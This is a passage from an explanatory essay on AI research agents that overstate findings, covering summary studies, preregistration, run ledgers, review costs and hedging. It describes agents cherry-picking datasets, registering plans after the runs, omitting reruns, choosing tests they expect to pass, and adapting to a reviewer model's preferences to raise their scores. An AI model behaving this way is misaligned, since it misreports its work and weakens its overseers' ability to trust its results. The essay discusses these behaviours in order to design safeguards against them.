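Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the instructions. One version asked for a summary, and another also told the model to stay faithful to the text and not introduce inaccuracies. The request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows the share of texts with broad conclusions for 100 medical abstracts. In the original abstracts, the share was 20%.

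| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy may make inaccuracy more prominent, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. The instruction also didn't mention scope, so a model could follow it by getting every fact right and still write "reduces" instead of "reduced".

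Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that summaries and abstracts are different genres. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious, while readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. The study counts any broader claim as an overgeneralization, even a reasonable one. Grawitch is right that the percentages measure departures from the text, not false statements. The objection has less force when an agent writes up its own experiment, because its claims are then judged against the evidence itself rather than a cautious abstract.

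The newest models in the study also date from early 2025. Grawitch tried the prompts on the study's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same widening, but a test on one article is too little to show that newer models no longer have the problem.

A test with current models suggests that they haven't, and that instructions can help under the right conditions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied agents that search the literature and write reports. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (unsupported). For two of the systems, the table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated (a score of 3 or more).

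| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original task, with web search | 29% | 61% |
| The same, plus instructions to match claims to evidence | 26% | 44% |
| The full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| The full text and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked much better when the agents had the evidence in front of them. In the original task, Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they had probably never seen many of the exceptions they were told to respect. An agent that writes its paper from a positive summary of its experiments, as in the projects by Trehan and Chopra, is in a similar position and needs the raw results as well as a reminder to be careful.

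The scores come from a model judge, and one of the two human annotators confirmed 62% of the claims it had scored 3 or more. The annotators also disagreed with each other on many borderline claims, so the percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how many claims are wrong.

### Deciding before the results are in

Some failures are easier to prevent than to detect. An agent can't quietly switch to its best dataset if it has already named the dataset in a public plan. In the invented example, the plan could specify 16 seeds per side, one dataset and one measure. It could also allow the agent to claim an improvement only if the average gap exceeds 0.55 points, which is 1.96 standard errors when the standard deviation is 0.8 points.

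Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central registry for all hypotheses that AI systems generate. A registry for agents has to record outcomes as well as plans, because an agent can write a hundred plans in an afternoon. If it tests a hundred useless methods at the usual 5% false alarm rate, about five will appear to work. Each of those five would have an impeccable plan, so readers need to see the other 95 results to recognize that the five could be false alarms.

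An agent could also run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. A job scheduler that refuses to start a run without a registered plan would prevent this. Plans for exploratory runs could just say "exploration", and the agent would then need fresh runs to confirm anything it found. A registered plan still doesn't guarantee a good experiment, because it may specify easy datasets or a weak baseline.

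A complete run ledger lists every run, including those that failed or that the agent cancelled. The system that launches the runs should keep the ledger, because an agent that forgets to mention a rerun in its paper may also forget to record it there. The ledger would make the count in step four of the claim review almost automatic.

Yin and colleagues propose keeping claim records in a log that only allows additions. If an agent withdraws a claim or discards a result, it leaves the old entry in place and adds a new one explaining the change. Each claim's entry can also note which value the agent read and what it compared it with. In the invented example, the entry for gradient variance would cite no results. The entry for "beats the baseline" would cite two result files, and a reviewer would see at once that there was only one run on each side.

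Runs that try to refute a claim also need compute set aside for them. In the TabPFN study, one agent left most of its credits unspent and another had few left for larger experiments. If an agent has enough compute for 40 training runs, its operators could hold back eight of them until it has written its claims. A separate reviewer would then choose what to run, because an agent that picks its own tests may pick ones it expects to pass. For claims about causes, the reviewer could use some of the runs on Eulig's regime-shift check.

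### What review costs

Having a model read a paper is cheap. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. The commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 and found fewer errors, though it caught more of the errors that the best single model missed than any other system did. Following up the comments takes more effort. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 66 of the 100 planted errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been valid, but someone had to read about 70 comments per paper to find out.

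*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports similar results for 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews covered 139 of the 145 major points that human reviewers raised. They also included 4 to 54 comments per paper that matched no human concern. Spending ten minutes on each of 54 comments would take nine hours.

Human attention for review is already scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of coding agents work for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

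Few teams could therefore put every sentence through all seven steps. They could start with the claims in the title and abstract, then check any others that someone plans to act on. A model is well suited to listing claims, linking them to files and counting runs, which leaves people more time for the budgets, the choice of refuting runs and the final wording.

### Hedging, and writing for the reviewer

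A reviewer that penalizes only overclaiming will teach agents to claim very little, or to hedge as heavily as the agent did in the personality paper. An agent can satisfy such a reviewer by adding "may" to every sentence, but readers learn nothing more about what it tested. A specific limitation such as "We tested one model on one dataset" is more useful than "This may not generalize", which is true of almost any experiment, because it shows readers what to check next.

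Reviews should count claims that are too weak as well as those that are too strong. Peters and Chin-Yee counted both and found that the newer models narrowed a finding in at most 7% of summaries. Singha Roy and colleagues found slightly fewer main conclusions in the reports with the fewest overstatements. In the examples they examined, the agent had usually kept the central point and added the missing conditions, so the drop in overstatements didn't come only from vaguer writing.

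Agents may also learn what a particular reviewer likes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by models. An AI judge reversed the order. On the rating scale used in chess, it gave GPT-5.2 2,490 for overall usefulness and the human authors 310. An agent that revised its paper until this judge approved would learn to sound more like a language model. The AI reviewers of the 117 papers by coding agents tended to reward honesty about negative results, so an agent could also raise its score by admitting small faults.

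Using a reviewer model from a different company may help, since different models miss different errors. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together found 83% of the planted errors, about 12 percentage points more than the best single model. But an agent that sees every review can adapt to six reviewers just as it can to one. The operators could hide some checks from the agent, such as a test on a dataset it has never seen or a baseline run it doesn't know about, and report the results whether or not they support the paper.
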